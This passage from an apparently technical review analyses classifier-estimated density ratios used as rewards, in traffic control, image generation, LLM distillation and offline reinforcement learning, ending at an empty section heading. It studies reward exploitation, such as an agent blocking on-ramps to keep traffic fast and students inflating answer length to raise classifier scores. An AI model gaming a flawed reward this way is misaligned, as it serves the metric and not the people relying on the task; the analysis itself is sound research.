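In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a classifier to restrain an agent that pursues a separate reward. In one simulation, the agent controls a few cars and earns a reward for the average speed of traffic. Without restraint, it learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. The team therefore penalises the agent for departing from a trusted base policy, based on how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there (its occupancy measure). A penalty on actions alone can miss serious changes. For example, slightly lower insulin doses can gradually lead to dangerous glucose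 levels.

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so a classifier estimates their ratio. If the base policy is the reference and the agent supplies the negatives, the penalty on a state–action pair is proportional to exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the classifier's logit. For behaviour with a true log ratio of −10, the exponential is about 22,000. If the classifier was not trained on that behaviour and returns a neutral logit of 0, the exponential is 1 and the penalty almost vanishes. As in imitation, the agent therefore benefits when the classifier misclassifies unfamiliar behaviour as the reference's. The agent can then exploit any flaw in the speed reward that it finds there.

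As in imitation learning, updating the classifier corrects an excessive reward once the agent repeats the behaviour, but it does not correct an excessive penalty, because the agent avoids the penalised behaviour.

Overconfidence inside the sampled region can also weaken the penalty elsewhere. The algorithm divides every penalty by the square root of the estimated chi-squared divergence, which is the average of exp(−ℓ) over the agent's samples, minus 1. If the logit ℓ is −14 on one in a thousand of these samples and −1 on the rest, the penalty on the rest is about a twenty-sixth of what it would be without those few samples. Classifiers readily produce such extreme logits on behaviour found in only one source, as in the separable examples.

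Despite these risks, the penalty worked well. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, but only the occupancy penalty needs a classifier.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
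| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The estimated ratio was good enough to restrain the agent, but these results don't show how accurate it was in unfamiliar states. The finished policy's score also combines two separate problems, the classifier's own errors and the agent's exploitation of a flawed reward. In the traffic task, a version that used the KL divergence, applied to states only, had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. Either a classifier that missed the agent's new behaviour or a penalty that was too weak would produce such a failure.

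## Image and language generators trained against a classifier

Image generators and language models usually receive one score for a finished output, so changed physics or a harder route can't explain a failure as they could in simulated control. But nobody can calculate the true log ratio for photographs, or for answers from a closed model. Researchers have to infer extrapolation error from symptoms such as lost variety or very long answers, and an exact ratio with too high a reward weight λ can produce the same symptoms.

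### A frozen classifier on fixed image features

Beltran-Velez and colleagues deliberately use a simple frozen classifier in their method, Discriminator-Guided RL. They train only one linear layer, on top of fixed image features from DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images. The layer's weights depend on the class of object the image is meant to show, so within a class the logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

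They fine-tuned four image generators this way. On one of them, SiT, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Because FID uses features from only one network, Inception, they also measured the distance with features from DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and SigLIP. At λ = 1, the distance fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and feature network, and at the best of five values of λ it fell in all 16. These results are for sampling without guidance. Guidance is a common technique that makes images fit their class better but less varied. With guidance tuned for each generator, the distance still fell in 14 of the 16 combinations.

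A policy that had only learned to exploit the classifier's features should look better in those features but not in others. The table gives distances (lower is better) for another generator, REPA, with λ = 1 and no gradient penalty.

| Generator | Measured with Inception | Measured with DINOv2 | Measured with DINOv3 | Measured with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.43 | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
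| Trained with a DINOv2 classifier | 2.14 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
| Trained with a DINOv3 classifier | 3.02 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Trained with a SigLIP classifier | 2.34 | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 |
| Trained with an Inception classifier | 5.68 | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 |

With the DINOv2 classifier, every distance fell by more than half, including the three that the classifier had no access to. At λ = 1, the generator was therefore responding mostly to real differences between its images and photographs. The Inception classifier hardly helped, even when the results were measured with Inception's own features. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that Inception, which was trained only to classify objects, doesn't represent visual quality in a form that a linear layer can use.

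The team then varied λ over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The distance measured with DINOv2 was lowest at 5 to 10 and rose at higher values. At 20 the generator lost coverage, meaning that fewer real images had a generated image close to them, and by 40 it had collapsed. The team chose λ = 10 as the default. At that setting, four models that predict human preferences, none of which were used in training, gave the new images higher average scores for every generator.

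### Three explanations for the collapse

The gradient penalty, which here penalizes the logit's steepness at real photographs, improved results at λ = 10 but made them worse at λ = 1. Without it, REPA at λ = 10 collapsed into what the team calls high-reward regions. With a small penalty, λ = 10 gave better results than λ = 1 without one.

An exact log ratio would be enough to cause the collapse, since at λ = 10 the optimal policy goes far past the reference, as it did with the two normal distributions. What an exact ratio doesn't predict is that λ = 5 to 10 should work best. One reason could be that training stops well short of the optimum, and the team does say that larger values often help optimisation in practice. Another could be that the logits are too small. Suppose the classifier returns c times the true log ratio. The optimal policy is then proportional to

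q(x) (p(x)/q(x))^(cλ),

so only the product cλ matters. If a gradient penalty shrinks all logits to a tenth of their correct size, λ = 10 gives exactly the reference, while λ = 40 overshoots just as λ = 4 would with an exact classifier. At λ = 1 the policy would barely leave its starting point. This would account for the penalty helping at λ = 10 and hurting at λ = 1, a pattern that Beltran-Velez and colleagues call curious and leave open.

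The penalty applies only at photographs, so it generally does not constrain the reward for strange images. A linear layer is an exception because its weights are the same for every image of a class. Shrinking them at photographs makes the reward depend less on the features everywhere.

Shrinkage alone can't explain why λ = 10 with a small penalty beat λ = 1 without one. If the unpenalised logits were exact and training reached its optimum, no setting could beat λ = 1 without a penalty. So either training fell short of its optimum, or the unpenalised logits had the wrong shape as well as the wrong size.

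That makes extrapolation error possible. A linear layer's reward keeps rising as features move in the direction of its weights, even far from the features of any training image, and the team's algorithm follows the reward's gradient. At λ = 10, any error is also multiplied by ten. The results above fit this explanation about as well as they fit over-optimisation of a correct ratio. Testing values of λ between 1 and 10 without the penalty would help distinguish the two explanations. If the best of those runs matched the penalised run at λ = 10, the penalty would do little more than rescale the reward.

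A third explanation is the objective itself. Maximising the reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. A model that leaves out a fifth of what π* produces, but keeps the rest in the right proportions, has a divergence of only 0.22 nats. A model that produces things π* almost never produces can have a much larger one. A model that can't match all of π* will therefore tend to settle on part of it, which researchers call mode-seeking. Ye and colleagues show this in a toy problem with ten possible outputs, where the teacher's distribution has several peaks and the student's can have only one. The student concentrated on peaks it could represent when trained against a classifier, but spread across all the teacher's peaks when fine-tuned on the teacher's samples.

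Mode-seeking probably contributes to the loss of coverage, but it doesn't explain the effect of λ well. The objective is a reverse KL divergence at every λ, yet coverage dropped only at λ = 20. The image generators also start with varied outputs and aren't limited to fitting a single peak. Beltran-Velez and colleagues write that at λ = 40 the model "overfits to the discriminator's reward signal", which could mean either that the reward is wrong or that a correct reward has too much weight.

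They also compared four kinds of classifier on REPA. A small two-layer network on the fixed DINOv2 features did about as well as the linear layer. Retraining the whole of DINOv2 gave worse results at λ = 1 with no penalty. A network of the same design trained from scratch did worst, although it classified 95 per cent of held-out images correctly.

The held-out images came from the same two sources as the training images, so the 95 per cent accuracy doesn't apply to images the updated generator produced. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of the logit, while the reward uses its size. The poor result has two possible causes. The team points out that a classifier with access to the whole image can rely on artefacts unrelated to visual quality. Its log ratio could then be correct, and the generator would learn to remove faint traces while its animals stayed malformed. Alternatively, the extra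 freedom could give the generator many more ways to raise the score without making its images resemble photographs. Fixed features prevent both problems, so their success doesn't show which one mattered.

### An image reward that changes with the generator

Rewards based on human judgements can fail in the same way. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained their generators on ImageReward, a frozen model of human preferences. With a high reward weight, the images became noticeably brighter and whiter, though less so if the generator had first been trained against the classifier. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (November 2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of drift by retraining the preference model as a classifier.

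They started with PickScore, another model that predicts which images people prefer, as the reward for training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that generates several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than a set of reference images, which is a symptom of an overestimate, the team retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network with the logistic loss to tell the two sets apart. The reward therefore changes only after the overestimate has shown up in the scores.

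The baseline, Flow-GRPO, trains the same generator with PickScore as a fixed reward. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with the fixed reward and to 22.78 with the retrained one. Human experts still preferred the retrained method's images for quality in 70.0 per cent of comparisons, so PickScore doesn't measure the damage that people notice. Adding a KL penalty to the fixed reward kept the average at 21.84, barely above the starting value, and didn't improve the images. According to Mao and colleagues, a strong penalty prevents learning and a weak one doesn't prevent exploitation.

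The comparison between a fixed and a retrained reward is confounded because only the retrained-reward run had access to the reference images, which came from a different generator, Qwen-Image. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from correcting overestimates. The paper's largest human preference under a task-specific reward, 85.3 per cent for aesthetics when the task is to render legible text, doesn't involve a classifier. The reward for that task combined a fixed text-reading score with a measure of similarity to a reference image.

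In a second version, the reward comes from a new output layer on fixed DINOv2 features, as in Discriminator-Guided RL, but the team updates the layer ten times for every update of the generator. The reward also includes separate scores for patches of the image, which get 30 per cent of the weight. Experts preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred them to images from a generator fine-tuned directly on reference images in over 70 per cent of comparisons, for both aesthetics and quality, so access to the reference images can't explain the whole gain over the original generator.

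This output layer doesn't estimate a log ratio. Mao and colleagues train it with the hinge loss, which charges max(0, 1 − h) for a reference image with score h and max(0, 1 + h) for a generated one. Between −1 and 1, the expected loss at an image x is

p(x)(1 − h) + q(x)(1 + h) = p(x) + q(x) − h (p(x) − q(x)).

This loss is lowest at h = 1 if p(x) is larger than q(x), and at h = −1 if it is smaller. An ideal reward would therefore depend only on which source is more likely to produce the image. A photograph-like image that the generator makes half as often as it should would receive the same score as one it never makes. The result that λ = 1 recovers the reference doesn't apply, and extrapolation error can't be defined as a gap from the true log ratio. But the hinge loss, like the logistic loss, has no term for images that neither source has produced, so their scores are just as arbitrary.

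In an appendix, Mao and colleagues say that the generated images outscored the reference images throughout training. The curves are labelled with PickScore, text accuracy and DINO similarity, so they may show the original measures. If they instead show the reward being retrained, the updates never restored the reference images' higher scores, and the human preferences would be the only evidence that retraining worked.

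### Long answers from a frozen text classifier

Ye and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of frozen and refreshed classifiers for language models. In both versions, they first fine-tuned the student for one pass on GPT-5-Chat's answers. In the frozen version, they then held the student fixed while training the classifier for two passes on its answers, and used the frozen classifier as the reward. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student began to write excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The refreshed version showed no such change during its entire run of about 2,400 steps, roughly 800 of which were warm-up.

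The two versions differ in more than whether the classifier is refreshed. During the warm-up, the refreshed classifier trained on answers from a student that was itself still training, while the frozen classifier made two passes over answers from a single student. Longer training on nearly separable samples makes logits more extreme. A closer comparison would have frozen the refreshed version's classifier at the end of the warm-up.

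A slight and correct preference for length on ordinary answers could produce answers of 1,300 tokens, although extrapolation error is also a natural explanation, since that is about four times the teacher's average of 329. After full fine-tuning on the teacher's text, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 320 tokens on the main test set, nine fewer than the teacher. If both lengths are normally distributed with the same variance and the classifier has learned their exact log ratio, a policy with a KL penalty raises its average length by 9λ tokens. The average reaches the teacher's 329 at λ = 1 and 1,300 at λ = 109.

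The penalty in these experiments had a weight of 0.001. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so this weight corresponds to λ = 1,000 for a reward measured in standard deviations. The calculation shows that a classifier with no error could drive the length up this far, but it doesn't predict the actual run, because real answer lengths aren't normally distributed and a few hundred steps don't reach the optimum. Finding out whether the frozen classifier already favoured length would require comparing its scores for short and long answers to the same prompt before the reinforcement learning began.

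Refreshing didn't remove the pressure towards length. The table gives average lengths on the main test set, in tokens.

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's text | Refreshed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

On this test set, every student trained with the refreshed classifier wrote answers 13 to 33 per cent longer than the teacher's. The answers were also longer than the original model's, contrary to Ye and colleagues' claim that their method keeps that model's distribution of lengths, although the claim roughly holds on the other three test sets. The team chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the table may understate the increase.

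Training with the classifier improved answer quality. GPT-4o rated the 14-billion-parameter student's answers at 52.1, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning and 51.7 for the teacher. Automated judges can favour long answers, but human annotators also preferred the students trained with the classifier in most comparisons.

A stronger classifier didn't give a better reward. When Ye and colleagues paired the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter classifier instead of one its own size, the student's rating fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the student's warm-up also lowered the rating, which they attribute to the classifier telling the two models apart too easily. Both results fit the density experiments, in which easily separable samples gave unreliable ratios, but neither comparison included a measurement of the ratio's error.

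### A length preference visible in the coefficients

The preference for length is easy to inspect in a classifier with only a few named inputs. Wiliński and colleagues describe each answer by eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and its length as a fraction of 2,048 tokens. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products separates GPT-5.1's answers from the student's, and log D is the reward. The demonstrations target two audiences, adults and children, and each audience has its own classifier.

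Before any reinforcement learning, the coefficients on length were already positive, at +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and those on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88. With the classifier frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Ignoring the products with other features, that growth alone raises the logit by

2.57 × 0.442 + 2.75 × 0.444 ≈ 2.4

for adults and by about 2.0 for children, which multiplies the odds of the answer being GPT-5.1's by about 11 and 8. The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. The student was therefore already longer than the reference at the start, and the reward still led it to write more.

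The team repeated the run from the same fine-tuned student but refitted the classifier on recent answers. The win rates are against the original model, as judged by another language model.

| | Frozen classifier | Refreshed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average length during training | rises to 1,480 tokens | stays near 648 tokens |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a student answer | 0.076 | about 0.54 |
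| Win rate with all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

This comparison is better evidence than the one by Ye and colleagues, because both runs used the same features, starting student and initial fitting procedure. Removing length from the inputs eliminated almost all of the frozen classifier's disadvantage. The failure therefore came through length, and the slope that caused it was already present in the fit to ordinary samples. Refreshing the classifier suppressed the failure, although the answers remained about a fifth longer than the demonstrations.

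Wiliński and colleagues treat the fall of the second row to 0.076 as a sign of exploitation, because the student's answers now nearly always outscore the demonstrations. An exact ratio can produce the same reversal. With the two normal distributions and λ = 2, a reference sample has the higher log ratio only 1.7 per cent of the time, even though the classifier makes no errors. The low value therefore shows that the policy has gone past the reference in the direction the classifier rewards, but not that the classifier has the wrong ratio there.

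An error in the ratio is still plausible here, because a formula with squares and products can fit ordinary lengths well and keep rising at lengths with few samples. Since the classifier has only eight inputs, researchers could check by collecting enough long answers from both sources and comparing their frequencies directly.

The effect also depends on which model training starts from. When training began from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, the frozen classifier didn't cause a comparable growth in length, and the win rate was 67.0 per cent with the frozen classifier and 72.1 per cent with refreshing. All the win rates come from a single automated judge, and the published confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

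### Older answers as negatives

The older comparisons with which Ma and colleagues fill half of each classifier batch come from a pool of recent teacher and student answers. They call the student answers in this pool persistent negatives. The reinforcement learning itself still uses only new answers. If π is the current student and h the distribution of answers in the pool, the optimal score becomes

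log(p(x) / (0.5 π(x) + 0.5 h(x))),

plus a constant for each prompt.

In their example with two kinds of answer, A and B, the teacher gives A 80 per cent of the time and the current student 20 per cent. With new negatives only, the gap between the optimal scores is the 2.77 found earlier. If the pool is evenly split, the share of A among the negatives is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the share of B is 0.65. The gap is then

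log((0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65)) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01.

With a KL penalty measured from the current student and λ = 1, an update would raise the share of A from 20 per cent to 80 per cent with the larger gap and to 65 per cent with the smaller one. The pool therefore slows the student's approach to the teacher and limits how far the student can follow a mistaken score in one round.

The same pool makes the student overshoot at the end. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80 per cent while the pool is still evenly split. The correct gap is zero, but the mixture contains 65 per cent A, so the optimal gap is log 2.15, or 0.77. Another full update would raise the share of A to 90 per cent. The error disappears once the pool consists of answers from students that match the teacher.

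In practice, the pool's answers are much closer to the current student's than the example suggests. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, which Ma and colleagues equate to 16 training steps out of 748. It can help the classifier retain what it learned from a recent mistake, but not from one at the start of training. Like any set of past answers, it contains only answers that some student has already produced.

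Ma and colleagues compared persistent negatives with Ye and colleagues' version on two student models, using four test sets and three automated judges. Both versions used the same number of classifier examples and updates. Persistent negatives raised the average rating by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer, and scored higher in all 24 comparisons. Ma and colleagues point out that these comparisons aren't independent, because they share prompts, reference answers and grading instructions. Each method had only three training runs per student.

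The classifier was also steadier. In one run of each method, the team measured, just before each update, how often the classifier ranked the teacher's answer above a new student answer.

| | New negatives only | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

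An accuracy below 0.5 means that the student's answers outscored the teacher's more often than not. This reversal was much milder than the one under the frozen regression, and the next updates evidently corrected it. But each classifier was tested on its own student's answers, so the steadier accuracy could come from a steadier student. The team therefore had both final classifiers score the same 1,024 answers. Their rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool changed the reward, though this doesn't establish that the change caused the better ratings.

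The theory gives limited support for the claim that older negatives make the reward more accurate. The formula for the optimal score still requires that every answer have positive probability and that the classifier be able to give any answer any score. Another result is that including older negatives reduces the reward's mean squared error if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it introduces, which is true almost by definition. This result also assumes that a classifier trained only on new negatives is right on average, so it ignores systematic extrapolation error.

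### Small score differences that become large rewards

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in Ye and colleagues' method. The classifier learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO uses only the differences in score among the student's own answers to a prompt. It subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. If a prompt has two answers, with scores of 1.00 and 1.02, the normalised rewards are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 1 and 3. In the first case, an error of 0.03 is enough to reverse the rewards.

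Cui and colleagues use the convexity of the pairwise loss to prove that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt score the same. Taken alone, the proof overstates the problem, because the scores can't vary independently when teacher and student give similar answers. In the example with answers A and B, the optimal classifier's scores for two kinds of student answer differ by 2.77. The argument is strongest when the classifier can recognise nearly every student answer. The loss is then close to zero however much the scores of those answers differ, so training hardly constrains the differences. The classifiers in Ma and colleagues' runs, with accuracies near 0.9, were partway to this point.

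In a full run of the original method, between 8 and 9 per cent of prompts had a spread of scores below 15 per cent of the overall standard deviation, and this share stayed about the same throughout. When the team added noise to the scores at 10 per cent strength, the best answer in a group still ranked first only 80 per cent of the time.

The remedy adds a term to the classifier's training that pulls the scores of each group of eight answers towards a fixed, bell-shaped spread around their average. Before the policy update, it also applies a power function that enlarges the differences that are already large. With both changes, the best answer still ranked first 91 per cent of the time under the same noise. On the main test set, the average rating of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 48.44 to 50.19, and that of the Llama student of the same size rose from 46.51 to 49.07.

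The fixed spread conflicts with using the classifier to estimate the ratio. If the student matched the teacher, all its answers would have a true log ratio of zero, so any spread would be an error. The practical harm may be small, because GRPO rescales even tiny differences to a standard size.

This weakness can add to extrapolation error because, when the other answers score alike, dividing by the standard deviation gives a slight overestimate the same weight as a large one. It can also mislead the student on ordinary answers. Sampling more answers per prompt did little to help. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number for a small Llama student, the share of prompts with such a narrow spread of scores fell only from 8.0 to 6.8 per cent.

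## How far the comparison with offline reinforcement learning holds

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without letting the policy act in the environment. It suits tasks where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state. A model can fit all these records and still be badly wrong about actions the records don't include.

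Many offline algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. The reward and the next state come from the records. The action π(s′) comes from the policy, and the records may contain nothing like it. The network still returns a number for it, and that number becomes part of the target for a step that the records do contain.

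*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. It lists three causes: a lack of data near the action in question, too few records to estimate how often each next state follows, and a training loss that weights actions by how often they appear in the records instead of how often the policy would choose them.

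### One algorithm, three datasets

Their experiments used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network, the latter trained to choose the action with the highest value. DDPG normally learns from a store of its own past experience, so in principle it should also learn from another agent's. The team tested this on Hopper, the one-legged robot, with five random seeds for each of three datasets.

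| Condition | Source of the data | Noise added to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent experienced in 1 million steps of training | 0.5 |
| Concurrent | The growing experience of an agent that trains alongside the offline agent for 1 million steps | 0.1 |
| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained agent | not stated |

In all three conditions, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that gathered the data. Fujimoto and colleagues checked the value estimates by starting from 100 recorded state–action pairs, running the current policy to the end of the episode and adding up the rewards. The estimates were highly unstable with the final buffer and diverged in the other two conditions. The paper plots returns and values as curves but does not tabulate the numbers.

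The concurrent condition is the most informative because both agents use the same algorithm and learn from the same data. They differ only in their random starting weights and in which of them acts, yet the offline agent did much worse in every trial. If the acting agent overrates an action, it tries the action and the disappointing result enters the data. The offline agent can't test its own estimates this way, so its mistakes persist unless the acting agent happens to try the same actions.

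The imitation data came from the best of the three policies, but the offline agent failed to learn from it. Expert data contains few bad actions, so it provides little evidence that such actions are bad. The agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates rose rapidly.

Fixed data don't always cause this failure. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour, because random actions covered those small spaces well enough. This result shows that the failure depends on coverage, although the paper's abstract calls algorithms such as DDPG incapable of learning from data unrelated to their current policy.

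### How one overrated action spreads

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can leave for a reward of 5 or continue to state B for no reward. In B it can stop for a reward of 1 or jump for no reward, and either choice ends the episode. The training data include every action except jumping, which the network wrongly values at 10. With γ = 0.9, training gives continuing from A a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, although its true value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

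| State and action | In the records? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, leave | yes | 5 | 5 |
| A, continue | yes | 0.9 | 9 |
| B, stop | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, jump | no | 0 | 10 |

The target for continuing is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent continues, jumps and earns nothing instead of 5. Both actions available in A appear in the records, but the agent still chooses the wrong one. More records of continuing would only bring its estimate closer to the false value of 9. If there were a state before A, its value would be too high as well.

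The error can also feed itself. Suppose that a recorded action earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state, so that its true value at γ = 0.9 is 10. Because the network generalises between actions, it always values an unrecorded action in that state 20 per cent above the recorded one. The target for the recorded action is then

1 + 0.9 × 1.2 Q = 1 + 1.08 Q.

Repeated updates raise the estimate from the correct value of 10 to 11.8, then 13.7, and to more than 1,000 after 50 updates. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, a persistent overestimate of just over 1 per cent is enough to make the values diverge.

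Simpler methods than neural networks can fail too. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a problem with two states and two actions, where only action 1 in the first state earns a reward. The best policy takes action 1 there and action 0 in the second state, which leads back to the first. They give this policy's two steps to an algorithm that estimates an action's value by averaging over similar recorded states. With only one example of each action, the algorithm must give that action the same value in both states. At γ = 0.99, it values action 1 at 50.3 and action 0 at 49.7, so the agent chooses action 1 in both states, although that action earns nothing in the second.

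### Where the two problems match and where they differ

A density-ratio classifier used as a reward shares a weakness with offline reinforcement learning, because it trains on one distribution of outputs and then scores another. In both settings, the average training error bounds the error on the policy's choices only up to a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the data. In both, optimisation also favours choices that are scored too high, which Fujimoto and colleagues note can produce a persistent overestimate.

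| | Offline value learning | Frozen classifier | Refreshed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do training targets include the model's own estimates? | Yes | No | No |
| Correct answer for an output outside the data | Its true value | The log ratio, unless p and q are both zero | The log ratio, unless p and q are both zero |
| New evidence once the policy favours an overrated output | None | None | Negative labels |

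A classifier is trained on labels that record where each sample came from, so an overestimate for one output never enters the training target for another, although both estimates can still be wrong together. Like value estimates in offline reinforcement learning, a classifier's logits can grow without limit, but they do so because the samples are separable.

In simulated control, the classifier's reward usually trains a value function, which carries errors back to earlier states. If the reward is too high by 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the value is too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The error grows no larger than this as long as the agent can try its actions, because the reward doesn't depend on the value estimates. If the value function also learns from fixed data, its own extrapolation error adds to the classifier's. Most of the image and language generators in the previous section avoid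 this added error because they have no value function.

Missing data also mean something different in the two settings. In the example, jumping has a true value of 0, which trying it would reveal, whereas an off-support output has no correct ratio. This makes caution less risky for a classifier, because a very low score for something the reference never does does no harm if the aim is to reproduce the reference. An offline learner can't assume this, because an untried action might be the best one available. The classifier has the same problem with unsampled outputs, since some of them may be rare but genuine reference behaviour.

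The largest difference is in how new data gets labeled. Refreshing a classifier requires no outside source of labels, because the trainer knows that the policy produced the new samples. An offline learner can propose an action missing from its dataset, but only the environment can supply the reward. Refreshing the classifier therefore resembles ordinary online reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries overrated actions and learns from the results. Producing new samples still requires a simulator or a robot in control tasks, but only computing time for text and images.

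The frozen classifier is the closer match to offline learning, and the match is almost exact when each episode lasts one step. The term γ Q(s′, π(s′)) then disappears, and an offline learner predicts rewards from recorded actions and chooses the action with the best prediction. A frozen text classifier that scores whole answers works the same way, with source labels in place of rewards. Answers grew longer under the frozen classifiers of Ye and colleagues and of Wiliński and colleagues, which is a failure of this one-step kind. But the people training those students could have collected new negatives at any time, which an offline learner cannot do.

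### Rewards learned from fixed data

Both problems occur together in offline inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must infer a reward from recorded demonstrations and can't test policies in the environment. In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the term "reward extrapolation error" for a learned reward that misleads the agent in situations the data don't cover. They distinguish it from extrapolation error in the value function, which earlier offline research had studied.

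Their method first trains a model of the environment on all the recorded data, which usually combine expert demonstrations with lower-quality behaviour. It then alternates between improving a policy inside this model and updating the reward r to minimise

Z · E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β r] + Z · E[r²].

Here E is an average and Z is a normalising constant. The first term lowers the reward for whatever the policy does in the model, and the second raises it for the expert's actions. The weight β adjusts the reward for each recorded state–action pair, and the squared term keeps all rewards moderate.

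This is close to training a classifier. Suppose that β is zero, so that Z = 1, and that the squared term averages equally over expert pairs and the policy's pairs. If p and q are the frequencies of a pair in these two sources, the minimum is at

r = (p − q)/(p + q) = 2D − 1,

where D is the optimal classifier's probability. The policy's behaviour in the model supplies fresh negatives, so CLARE replaces real interaction with simulated interaction. Those negatives are only as realistic as the model, and pairs that neither source produces still have no term in the loss.

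The weights β account for the model's errors. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and each network also predicts the spread of its error. If the largest predicted spread for a pair exceeds a threshold u, the pair counts as uncertain. CLARE makes the reward more cautious by ignoring what the expert did in uncertain pairs. It cancels the reward increase for these expert pairs and divides their weight among the pairs where the model is more certain. If the data consists only of 10,000 expert pairs and 2,000 of them are uncertain, the weight of each of the other 8,000 rises by a quarter.

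Yue and colleagues support this design with a bound on how far the policy's average reward can fall below the expert's. The bound is the sum of the model's average error multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), the policy's distance from the expert data, and the distance of those data from the expert's true behaviour. At their setting of γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198. With true rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once the average model error exceeds about 1 per cent. The bound also doesn't limit the error of the learned reward at any particular pair.

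The CLARE experiments used four simulated robots, with 10,000 state–action pairs each. In the mixed datasets, half the pairs came from the expert and half from either a mediocre policy or a random one. The last column shows a baseline that applies conservative offline learning to the values but learns the reward in the ordinary way.

| Robot | Expert's score | CLARE, expert data | CLARE, half mediocre | CLARE, half random | Conservative values only, expert data |
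|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 | 23 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 | 35 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 | −0.4 |

CLARE had the highest score of the six methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Hopper with expert data only, where IQ-Learn scored highest, at 2,854. With expert data only, CLARE nearly matched the expert on Walker2d but reached less than half the expert's score on HalfCheetah. Much of that shortfall came from having too few demonstrations. In a separate test that included 50,000 mediocre pairs, increasing the number of expert pairs from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the HalfCheetah score from 5,207 to 10,930.

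The type of extra data mattered more than the amount. With 5,000 expert pairs alone, CLARE scored 1,978 on Ant. Adding 5,000 mediocre pairs raised this to 3,879, but adding 5,000 random pairs left it at 1,960. The mediocre pairs extend coverage but also contain some good actions, so the improvement may not come only from lower extrapolation error.

More caution didn't always help either. Of the three thresholds that Yue and colleagues tried, the middle one was best in nine cases and the most cautious in three. On Ant with expert data only, the most cautious threshold scored 2,747, against 3,926 for the middle one. They chose the threshold for each dataset by its score in the true environment, which a learner restricted to recorded data couldn't do.

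### Putting the caution into the values

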